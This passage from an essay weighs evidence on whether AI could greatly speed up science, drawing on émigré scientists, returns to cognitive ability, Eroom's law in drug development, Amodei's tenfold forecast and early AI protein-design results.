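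AIs doing research would avoid some of these limits. A university doesn't need a vacant professorship to run another copy of a model, and if it replaced a mathematician with a model, it could run a thousand copies. The total amount of thinking would then rise enormously, unlike when Soviet mathematicians took American posts.

Attention would remain scarce as long as people had to read and judge the results, but machines might use existing knowledge better than people do. American organizations had been translating Soviet scientific journals since 1949, but American scientists often ignored the translations. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and a machine searching the translated journals could have found reports of it from 1960 and 1961.

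It is harder to say whether AI would bring what made the émigrés valuable. They arrived with decades of training in a separate tradition and knowledge that wasn't in any book their new colleagues had read. The students they supervised also went on to produce more than other students. A thousand copies of one model, trained mostly on published work, would have much less new knowledge to offer each other or the field. They might still make discoveries by thinking for longer or trying more approaches, but the history of émigré scientists provides little evidence of that, because it doesn't separate the effect of what the newcomers knew from the effect of how well they could think.

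### From 10 percent more to ten times as much

All these changes were tiny compared with what AI companies hope to bring about. A tenfold rise in cognitive input would be an increase of 900 percent, whereas the Soviet émigrés added about 1 percent to the number of American mathematicians, or 2 to 3 percent weighted by citations. Even in the ten most Soviet-style fields, they came to write only about 12 percent of the papers. Waldinger's figures are for a 10 percent loss.

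Small changes are a poor guide to large ones because very different theories predict similar effects from small ones. Suppose that thinking and everything else, such as equipment, each account for half the cost of research, and that only the amount of thinking increases. The table shows how research output changes if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, or 0.5.

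| Increase in thinking | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.9 percent higher | 4.8 percent higher |
| Tenfold | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Thousandfold | 32 times | 2 times |

The two forecasts differ greatly after a thousandfold increase, but after a 10 percent increase they differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, far too little for a study of émigrés, deaths or visa lotteries to detect.

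## Does greater individual ability bring greater results?

Studies of émigrés and visa lotteries mostly concern the effect of having more minds, but AI companies also hope to build better ones. Cowen's main evidence against expecting much from better minds is the wage returns to IQ, which he told Patel are "amazingly low".

### Test scores and pay

The best data come from the Nordic countries, where armies tested most young men for decades and tax offices recorded their later earnings. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) matched the scores of about 1.18 million Swedish men, tested at around 18, with their earnings between the ages of 30 and 56. Men who scored one standard deviation higher, equivalent to 15 IQ points, earned about 20 percent more. At that rate, a man with an IQ of 130 would earn about twice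 as much as a man with an IQ of 70.

A doubling is significant, though Cowen also called the returns "pretty insignificant". He is right that the scores predict any one person's pay poorly, since they account for at most 5 percent of the variation in earnings. Army psychologists also interviewed the men and rated traits such as emotional stability, and these ratings predicted earnings about as well as the ability tests did. In Finland, the trend favors Cowen's view. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) reports that the value of cognitive skills to men in their late thirties fell between 2001 and 2015, while the value of other skills rose.

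Among Swedish men, an extra standard deviation of ability goes with 20 percent higher earnings, but only 3 percent among those with the same education and occupation. The smaller figure is weaker evidence for Cowen than it seems, because it leaves out the main ways in which ability raises earnings. A clever boy who becomes a surgeon earns far more than he would have as a hospital porter, and comparing him only with other surgeons hides this. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) used tests taken at age ten, before people had made any choices about schooling, and found that most of the return to ability comes through those choices. Bastani and his co-authors made a fairer comparison, between brothers, who share parents and a home, and the estimated effect on earnings fell by only about a fifth.

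### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Another Swedish study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), seems to show that ability stops mattering near the top of the pay scale. In records of 59,000 men, average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the researchers think luck and social background probably explain much of who gets the best-paid jobs.

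Sweden's neighbors Finland and Norway don't show this pattern. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö examined more than 350,000 men in each country and found that average ability rises fastest among the very highest earners. Cowen welcomed their result in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), and recalled that his book *Talent* had described the top performers in virtually any field as extremely smart.

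Nobody has explained the difference between the countries. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, suggests that future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test, or that the two countries draw the line between earnings and capital income differently. The second suggestion fits Bastani and colleagues' finding that ability predicts capital income about three times as strongly as it predicts earnings. If the ablest Swedes take much of their income as dividends, a study of wages will not count it. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because even in Finland the average test score among the top 1 percent of earners is only at about the 80th percentile, so many people with ordinary earnings scored higher than many top earners.

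Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay. Suppose that in some country each additional IQ point raises a person's pay by 1 percent, and a few people picked at random win an enormous lottery prize. The winners are the richest people in the country and have average IQs, so ability appears to decline at the highest incomes. But another IQ point still raises everybody else's pay by 1 percent.

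Cowen's position is more subtle than "amazingly low" suggests. In Patel's 2022 interview, *Tyler Cowen*, he accepted that the returns to intelligence are convex, meaning that each extra point brings more than the last, but said that they "only cash out for people good at all these other things". In effect, he was claiming that traits multiply. If a person's results equal ability times determination, raising ability from 2 to 4 adds 2 to the results of someone whose determination is 1, and 20 to those of someone whose determination is 10. On that view, average returns can be low even if returns are very high for a few people, who probably include many of the scientists and inventors who matter most for growth.

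### Why pay is a poor measure of discovery

Wages measure what an employer will pay for someone's work, which can be far less than the work is worth to everyone else. For example, a mathematician who proves a useful theorem usually gets a salary but no royalties. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, and the rest went mostly to consumers.

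Ability also seems to matter more for invention than for pay. Terviö cites research on Finnish conscripts in which about 7 percent of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. If inventors keep only a small part of the value they create, most of the benefit of their ability won't appear in their pay.

Wages can also overstate the value of ability. If two companies suing each other both hire cleverer lawyers, the lawyers earn more but their extra cleverness largely cancels out. But this debate is mostly about discovery, where wages probably understate the value of ability.

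### Differences within the top 1 percent

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. His team gave the SAT, a college entrance exam for 17-year-olds, to very able children of 12 or 13, many of whom had never studied algebra. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish between these children because nearly all of them get nearly everything right. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, and *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reviews what became of them.

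By age 33, about 25 percent of a group from the top 1 in 100 of ability had earned doctorates (including law and medical degrees), compared with more than half of a group from the top 1 in 10,000. But the groups differed in other ways too, since the researchers recruited them in different years and parts of the country. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) therefore made comparisons within the earlier groups, which included 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 percent. The quarter with the highest math scores earned more doctorates and patents than the quarter with the lowest, and more of them got tenure at leading universities.

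RIOT IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, credits the figures on its page *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* to a 2009 review by Lubinski. The figures are best read as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3 for patents means that if 5 in 100 people in the lower group held a patent, about 14 in 100 in the higher group would.

| Outcome | Odds for the top quarter of the top 1 percent, relative to the bottom quarter |
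|---|---|
| Income in the top 5 percent | 2.3 times |
| Patent | 3.0 times |
| Doctorate | 3.6 times |
| Literary or scholarly publication | 4.6 to 5.0 times |

Income shows the smallest difference, which is another reason to doubt that pay is a good measure of what ability achieves.

These results are strong evidence against the *threshold hypothesis*, the belief that ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews the wider research and finds little consistent evidence for a threshold. But it also reports a correlation of only 0.19 between ability and creative achievement in science, so ability accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. That figure comes largely from questionnaires in which people rate their own achievements, so the true link is probably stronger,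 though still far from decisive.

Lubinski and Benbow also compared their most able group, people who had scored at least 700 on the math test before age 13, with graduate students at the top American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 percent of the graduate students had earned a patent, compared with 19 percent of the high scorers. The graduate students had shown less exceptional talent as children, but they had already chosen science and stuck with it. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 equally gifted adolescents from a different program. By age 40, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent had patents, but only 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university. Exceptional ability makes a research career much more likely, but most people who have it still do other work.

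### Mathematical olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a similar test at a higher level. Each country sends up to six high-school students, who try to solve six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

Each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.3 percent more citations later in life. A standard deviation among these contestants was about 11 points, which corresponds to about a third more publications and nearly 60 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. These teenagers had beaten almost everyone in their countries, so if talent stopped making a difference above some threshold, most of them should have been past it.

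Gold medalists who earned doctorates did better than other mathematicians too, including graduates of the ten best departments. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that a gold medalist is fifty times as likely as one of those graduates to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The figure is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants ever won one. Mathematicians also award at most four Fields Medals every four years, so a world with twice as much talent would have no more Fields medalists. The prize can therefore show who is best but not how much more mathematics the extra talent produced.

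### What else a test score measures

A high score at 13 or 18 reflects practice, schooling and family as well as ability. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge this, and define talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whatever produced it. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but won 64 percent of the gold medals, and differences in inborn mathematical ability are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A high score can also contribute to later success directly. A student with a very high SAT score gets into a better university, which may account for part of what the student later achieves.

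Contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent less than equally high-scoring contestants from rich ones, and received 56 percent fewer citations. They may have had worse universities at home or needed to earn money sooner. Cowen could cite this gap as evidence that talent is wasted in poor surroundings, while a critic could cite it as evidence that talent is in short supply among working mathematicians, since so many talented people never enter the field.

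Tests also miss some of the ability they are meant to find, which creates the opposite error. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman recruited gifted Californian children for a study, using a test that relied heavily on verbal skill. His team rejected two boys, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both grew up to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. Such errors make ability look less important than it is, so it isn't obvious whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

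### Clever countries

If ability benefits other people as well as the person who has it, its effects should be larger for whole countries than for individuals. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared the growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with their pupils' scores on international math and science tests. Countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, after allowing for how rich the countries were in 1960 and how long children spent in school.

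When a country's test scores are one standard deviation higher, the extra 2 percentage points of annual growth that go with them make it about 2.2 times as rich after forty years as it would otherwise have been. One standard deviation raises an individual Swede's earnings by 20 percent. Either able people greatly raise the incomes of everyone around them, or something that makes countries grow also raises their test scores.

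Growth could itself raise test scores, because richer countries can afford better schools and healthier children. Hanushek and Woessmann have two good replies. First, scores from early in the period predict later growth. Second, among immigrants to the United States, those from high-scoring countries earn more if they went to school in their home country, but not if they went to school in America. The immigrant result suggests that the scores reflect skills that employers pay for. It doesn't show that those skills caused forty years of rapid growth, which may also have needed sensible governments or open trade.

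Much of the pattern comes from East Asian economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, which were catching up with richer countries, as China did later. Even if schooling caused most of their growth, that is weak evidence about growth in countries that already lead. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites research finding that the most able 5 percent of a population have a disproportionate influence on innovation and national income, but cause and effect are hard to separate there too.

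### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in the United States for much of the twentieth century, and by more in some other countries. Psychologists call this the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. According to Terviö, Finnish conscripts' scores rose so steadily that the army apparently had to redraw its grade boundaries in 1996. By then the average grade had risen by the equivalent of about six IQ points.

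Skeptics can ask why all this extra intelligence didn't speed up growth. The answer depends on how large an effect one expected. Each decade's three-point rise is a fifth of a standard deviation. If Hanushek and Woessmann's figure applied to changes within one country, each rise should have added about 0.4 percentage points to the growth rate. American growth should then have gone from 2 percent to 4 over fifty years, but it didn't increase by anything close to that.

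By the Swedish wage estimate, a standard deviation raises earnings by 20 percent, so three extra points raise them by nearly 4 percent over the decade, or a little under 0.4 percent a year. This contribution is the same every year, so it doesn't make growth accelerate. About a fifth of ordinary 2 percent growth could therefore have come from rising intelligence without the growth figures looking any different. The Flynn effect is hard to reconcile with the national estimates taken at face value, but it is compatible with returns of the size that economists find for individuals.

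All this assumes that people became better at reasoning, but Flynn himself doubted that the scores meant quite that. Taken literally, they implied that the average American in 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 or less by modern standards, near the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. The gains were large on abstract puzzles but small in vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn attributed this to modern life, which had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the correct answer on the test was that both are mammals.

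That habit is useful to a programmer or a chemist, so the gain had some value, but it was narrower than a general rise in intelligence. Other traits changed at the same time. *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits* (Jokela et al., 2017) found that Finnish men born in 1976 scored 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations higher than men born in 1962 on personality traits that predict income, a rise about as large as the one in their cognitive scores. To the extent that the gains came only from familiarity with tests, intelligence rose less than the scores suggest, so we can't use the Flynn effect to measure what extra intelligence is worth.

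### Beyond the human range

None of these studies includes a mind much cleverer than the cleverest people, and the IQ scale can't easily describe one. An IQ is a person's rank among other people, converted into a number. On the modern scale, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200, so the scale can't measure minds far beyond the human range. It also has no true zero, so a mind can't be "twice as intelligent" in the way that a rope can be twice as long. This makes it hard to interpret Kording and Marinescu's observation that success doesn't rise in proportion to IQ.

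If we apply the Swedish estimate anyway, a worker ten standard deviations above average would earn only about six times the average wage. But that figure is an estimate of what employers would pay one man working normal hours in an economy of human workers. We can't use it to predict what a machine would achieve if it could see solutions that no human could.

Critics of the skeptical view can point out that the returns to ability show little sign of falling at the top of the human range, at least outside the Swedish wage data. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that, "other things being equal, more ability is always better". Critics can also argue that the whole human range may be small, since everyone in these studies has a brain of much the same size and design. If such slight differences separate an olympiad winner from an average student, a larger difference might have a far greater effect.

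A skeptic can answer that results may stop rising in a straight line with ability just beyond the range anyone has measured. Many of the rewards in these studies also depend on outperforming others, because a university has only so many tenured posts however good its mathematicians become. Patents and papers are less limited, but they measure discovery imperfectly. Extremely able people usually have other advantages too, such as good teachers and colleagues, that wouldn't automatically grow with a machine's intelligence.

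Chess is a rare case in which people have measured ability far beyond the human range, and the results give some support to both sides of the debate. The world champion would almost never win a game against the best programs, so the best human play was far from the limit. But when two of the best programs play each other from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw, and organizers of computer tournaments have to start games from lopsided positions to get a winner. A still stronger program would gain little against near-perfect play, probably because neither player can force a win. Some scientific questions may have a similar ceiling, as long-range weather forecasting does, while others may reward much greater ability than anyone has yet brought to them, and we can't tell which are which from human test scores.

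## How far science waits on experiments

A biologist who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to people and wait. Kelly criticized "thinkism" partly because of such delays. If most discoveries depend on slow experiments, even a brilliant machine would spend much of its time waiting for results.

Instruments can be scarce too. In late 2024 astronomers asked for about nine times as many hours on the James Webb Space Telescope as it had available. More astronomers with good ideas wouldn't have created more hours, though they might have made better use of them. Sometimes the data don't exist, which was Kelly's point about physicists without a collider. Even Amodei, who expects AI to speed up science enormously, isn't sure that superintelligent particle physicists would do much better than today's, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

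Drug development is a good test of how much waiting on experiments matters. It combines difficult thinking with slow experiments, and there are decades of figures on what companies spent and what that spending produced.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and his co-authors found that for each billion dollars drug companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation, the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is roughly a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They named the pattern *Eroom's law*, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

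Researchers' tools improved almost as fast as computer chips over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and testing a library of compounds against a protein costs a tenth of what it did in the mid-1990s. If any of these steps had been the main bottleneck, new drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

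Experiments explain only part of the decline. A new drug has to compete with old ones, which stay as good when their patents expire and they become cheap. Scannell calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, as if every new song had to outdo a Beatles record that people could already play for almost nothing. Regulators and the public also accept less risk than they did in the 1950s, and companies got into the habit of trying to solve problems by spending more. A hundredfold rise in cost therefore doesn't mean that discovery became a hundred times harder.

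The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals per billion dollars have since "bumped around flat", as Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year and now approves about twice as many, including 46 in 2025 according to Charles River, a company that does laboratory work for drugmakers. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell attributes much of the improvement to genetics. Researchers can now identify patients whose illness comes from one faulty gene, and usually test drugs for such illnesses more reliably. Many of these diseases are rare, so each new drug tends to help fewer people.

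The cost of bringing a drug to market has kept rising at the largest companies. According to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, it averaged $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about half after general inflation. These companies' expected return on research has recovered from 1.2 percent in 2022 to 7 percent, but it would be 2.9 percent without the new obesity and diabetes drugs. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering more than 80,000 clinical trials, concludes that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive" because so many drugs still fail late in development.

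Drug companies already have plenty of candidates to test. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, before a small dip this year. The number quadrupled, while yearly approvals only about doubled. An AI that only proposed more candidates would add to an already large supply.

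### Better tests or more compounds

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain why so much extra testing achieved so little. Before a company tries a drug in people, it tries many compounds in test tubes, cells and animals and keeps the ones that do best. These tests are only useful if the compounds that do well in them also do well in patients. Scannell and Bosley call this *predictive validity* and measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if the test ranks compounds exactly as patients' results would and 0 if it ranks them no better than chance. The quantity they care about is

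chance that a chosen compound works = share of compounds that pass the test and work / share that pass the test

Suppose 1 compound in 100 would work in patients. The table uses their model to show the chance that a compound works if it scores higher than nearly all the others.

| Correlation between test and patients | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
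|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 0.4 | 14 percent | 21 percent | 28 percent |
| 0.5 | 23 percent | 34 percent | 46 percent |
| 0.6 | 35 percent | 52 percent | 67 percent |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 14 to 21 percent. Improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it slightly more, with no extra compounds. When the test is nearly worthless, a hundred times as much testing barely helps. Scannell and Bosley find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can matter more than a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, change in the number of compounds tested, though most people in the industry would regard 0.1 as too small to notice.

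They also suggest why the tests may have got worse on average. Good animal tests for high blood pressure and bacterial infections led to good drugs, which became cheap and left little money to be made from further research. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where the tests are poor. This explanation fits the history well, but it is a hypothesis, since researchers rarely know how well a test predicts anything until many drugs have succeeded or failed. Scannell has also worked as a consultant on such tests, so he has some interest in people believing they matter.

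The model usually counts against the hope that AI will cure diseases by brute force. Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on the results of bad tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". But the same arithmetic could also support optimism about AI. Scannell and Bosley count the "gut feelings" of an expert chemist as a kind of test, because companies use them to choose compounds. A mind whose hunches correlated with patients' results at 0.6 instead of 0.4 would help more than a hundredfold increase in testing. It would need something to learn those hunches from, though, and Scannell thinks much of the published data is too poor.

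Money is part of the difficulty. When a company that has spent years developing a better test for a cancer drug publishes its first results in patients, it reveals which protein the drug targets. Competitors can then make their own drugs against the same protein without having paid for the test. Academics also have little reason to do this work, since checking whether sick mice resemble sick people is slow and rarely makes anyone famous. AI could make this checking cheaper, but somebody would still need to fund the laboratory work.

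### Thirteen years from target to patient

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 how long each step of drug development takes once researchers have chosen a *target*, usually a protein they want the drug to act on. Their estimates add up to 13.5 years. The trial sizes below are the FDA's, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Step | Years | What more thinking could shorten |
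|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule and refine it | 4.5 | Most of it, because a computer can reject bad molecules before anyone makes them |
| Test it in the laboratory and in animals | 1 | Some of it, though animals need time to show harm |
| Phase 1 trial: is it safe in 20 to 100 people? | 1.5 | Mainly planning and analysis |
| Phase 2 trial: does it seem to work in up to several hundred patients? | 2.5 | Planning, finding patients and choosing what to measure |
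| Phase 3 trial: does it beat the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients? | 2.5 | Finding patients and analyzing results, but not the treatment itself |
| Official review and launch | 1.5 | Writing and reading the application |

If AI cut the first 4.5 years to six months and changed nothing else, patients would get the drug four years sooner. That would be very valuable, but the whole process would still take nine and a half years. Even if the design took no time, the process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

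Parts of the trials could also go faster. A trial that needs 1,000 patients, signs up 50 a month and treats each for 18 months takes 38 months. An AI that searched medical records for suitable patients might raise recruitment to 200 a month, cutting the total to 23 months, including the same 18 months of treatment. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, sees growing opportunities to save time like this. But Phase 3 trials have so far been getting longer, by 12 percent in 2024 according to Deloitte.

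Better thinking might do more by preventing failures than by saving time. By Paul's figures, only about 12 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, and the worst losses come in Phase 2, where 34 percent succeed. If companies chose targets well enough to raise that to 68 percent, the same number of Phase 1 trials would produce twice as many drugs. Each drug would still take as long as before, so the number of new medicines a year would rise only after the better-chosen drugs had spent several years in trials.

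### Amodei's tenfold guess

Amodei accepts most of this but still expects biology to move about ten times faster. His essay lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, rules and habits that people won't or shouldn't give up, and the laws of physics. He thinks these limits will slow progress at first, but that greater intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around many of them, for example by inventing a laboratory test to replace a slow animal test.

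He also objects to picturing AI as a tool for analyzing other people's data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, decides which experiments to run, and directs robots or human assistants in the laboratory. Such a machine could produce new data, which answers the common complaint that AI can't improve on the data it gets.

His main argument starts from how biology advances. He thinks that more than half of its progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because:

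- a small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck
- scientists could often have made them years earlier
- many came from small projects with little money, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than resources
- most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

He concludes from this that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments would still take time and some would have to follow others.

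His reasons are sensible, but each has another explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets money, equipment and excellent students, which all help with the next one. Looking only at successes makes small projects seem more productive than they were, because it leaves out the small projects that failed.

CRISPR is also a less clear example than he suggests. He says that people had known about this part of bacteria's immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. Researchers found the odd repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria against viruses until 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A few scientists had proposed this purpose by 2005, so somebody cleverer might have guessed it sooner, but at least some of the delay was spent waiting for evidence.

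To get from ten times as many major discoveries to ten times as much progress, Amodei also assumes that everything else "mostly follows" from the discoveries. Suppose instead that they account for half of progress, and the other half, such as testing and refinement, doesn't speed up. If the two halves add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs both kinds of work in turn, and each now takes half the time, it moves only 1.8 times as fast.

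He calls the tenfold figure his guess and says he used no rigorous method to draw up his list of diseases likely to be cured, which includes most cancers. He trained as a biophysicist and knows laboratory work firsthand, though he also sells AI. Nobody has measured how often biologists are short of a good idea, so his estimate is best read as an informed opinion about it.

His timetable looks most fragile on clinical trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which is partly right. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 800 patients to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, but only about 50 if the effect is four times as large. *AriBio's AR1001 hits Phase 3 endpoint in Alzheimer's monotherapy* (The Biotech Times, 2026) describes a typical hard case, in which the drug slowed decline by 31 percent in patients who weren't on background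 treatment, but the result for the broader group of patients wasn't statistically significant. A drug that stopped the disease would have produced a much clearer result.

Safety is harder to establish in a small trial, because even a very effective drug can have a rare and terrible side effect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. With 50 patients, they can be that confident only that it is below about 1 in 17. Designing drugs more cleverly may make such harm less likely, but people would still want evidence that a drug is safe.

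Amodei's example of a fast trial is the COVID vaccines. Moderna finalized its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved such vaccines in about two months. But the trials had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease. Pfizer enrolled some 43,000 people and counted 170 cases. It reached that count within months because the vaccine worked very well and the virus was widespread. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed ten times as many people or taken ten times as long.

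His plan allows about a year for each drug, with a few attempts. If he is right, researchers could learn from five or more rounds of trials within the decade. They would get only one round if each takes nine years, which is how long a drug would still take if designing it were instant.

### Proteins that bind and drugs that work

AI is already good at the early part of the process. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialized models then supplied the exact sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*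 (2026). RFdiffusion, a specialized program, had a 19 percent success rate in its original paper, although the two tests used different sets of targets.

The models did better when they had an existing protein to improve. They redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. For fragments of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 new versions still bound.

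At an 11 percent success rate, a laboratory needs to test only 26 protein designs to be 95 percent sure of at least one success, assuming each design's chance is independent. At 0.1 percent, which is closer to what older computer methods achieved, it would need to test about 3,000. Thinking has replaced experiments here because models learned from proteins that laboratories had already studied. But a protein that sticks to its target may still fail as a drug, because it may break down in the blood, provoke the immune system, or act on a target that turns out not to matter in the disease.

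There is less evidence from patients. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, on which the agency should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its inventors combined machine learning with older physics-based simulation. One earlier candidate didn't get past Phase 1, and another failed in Phase 2. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) say in their title that *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

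But the lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI, because on Paul's timeline a project that chose its target in 2020 would reach patients in 2033. Success rates at each stage are better evidence. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2, which is about normal. These numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if AI had become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules and no better than people at identifying which target a drug should act on to cure the disease.

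Insilico Medicine reported a more encouraging result in 2025. It had used AI both to pick a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design the drug, rentosertib. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. The trial was too small and too short to settle whether the drug works, and a larger one will take years no matter how quickly the company found the molecule.

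### Fewer, better and parallel experiments

Optimists reply that better thinkers would need fewer experiments, choose them better and run more of them at once. The pharmacologist James Black's work on drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s is an example of choosing experiments well. Scannell told Lubroth that Black's team optimized some of these drugs in live animals, where they could measure acid, drug levels and side effects together. Each round was slow and covered only a few compounds, but it was "remarkably informative". Companies later tested vast numbers of compounds for how tightly they bound to a protein, and often found out only long afterwards that the tightest binders were useless for other reasons.

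AI can also use the results of one round of experiments to plan the next. OpenAI let GPT-5 revise a standard method for copying DNA while human scientists carried out each new version. After several rounds, the same amount of DNA yielded 79 times as many correct copies. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model directed an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. These experiments were quick and cheap to repeat, and success was easy to recognize. The same is true of a lot of the laboratory work that supports medicine, though not of most of medicine itself.

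Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the last. Suppose a project takes six rounds of two months each, and each experiment has four possible outcomes, each calling for a different next experiment. Running them in order takes six experiments and a year. A laboratory could finish in two months by running every experiment it might need at once, but that would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 experiments. If a clever scientist can rule out two of the four outcomes of each experiment in advance, the number falls to 63.

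So good thinking makes it far more affordable to run experiments in parallel, and cheap laboratories make good thinking more useful. This counters the claim that science must always go at its present speed. But experiments can't run in parallel when one needs something that another produces, such as a new strain of mouse. Parallel work is also harder with people than with cells. A company can build more incubators, but each extra trial for a rare cancer competes for the same few patients.

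### Waiting for a slow disease

Some experiments seem to require waiting that no amount of thinking could remove. The brain changes behind Alzheimer's disease can begin fifteen or twenty years before anyone notices a symptom. A researcher testing whether a pill prevents dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would have to wait for them to grow old, even with a million participants.

The usual way around this is a *biomarker*, something measurable that changes early and predicts the disease, such as a protein in the blood. If a drug lowers the protein within a year, doctors needn't wait twenty years for the symptoms. Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of aging may be the most important thing needed to extend human life. Intelligence should help a great deal in finding one, partly because hospitals and long-running studies have already collected decades of blood samples and medical records, which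 a machine could search for early signs that people missed.

But a biomarker can predict a disease without showing whether a treatment works. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, so they gave patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial later found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. Researchers can trust a biomarker only after they have checked at least once, with a similar kind of treatment, that improving it prevents the illness.

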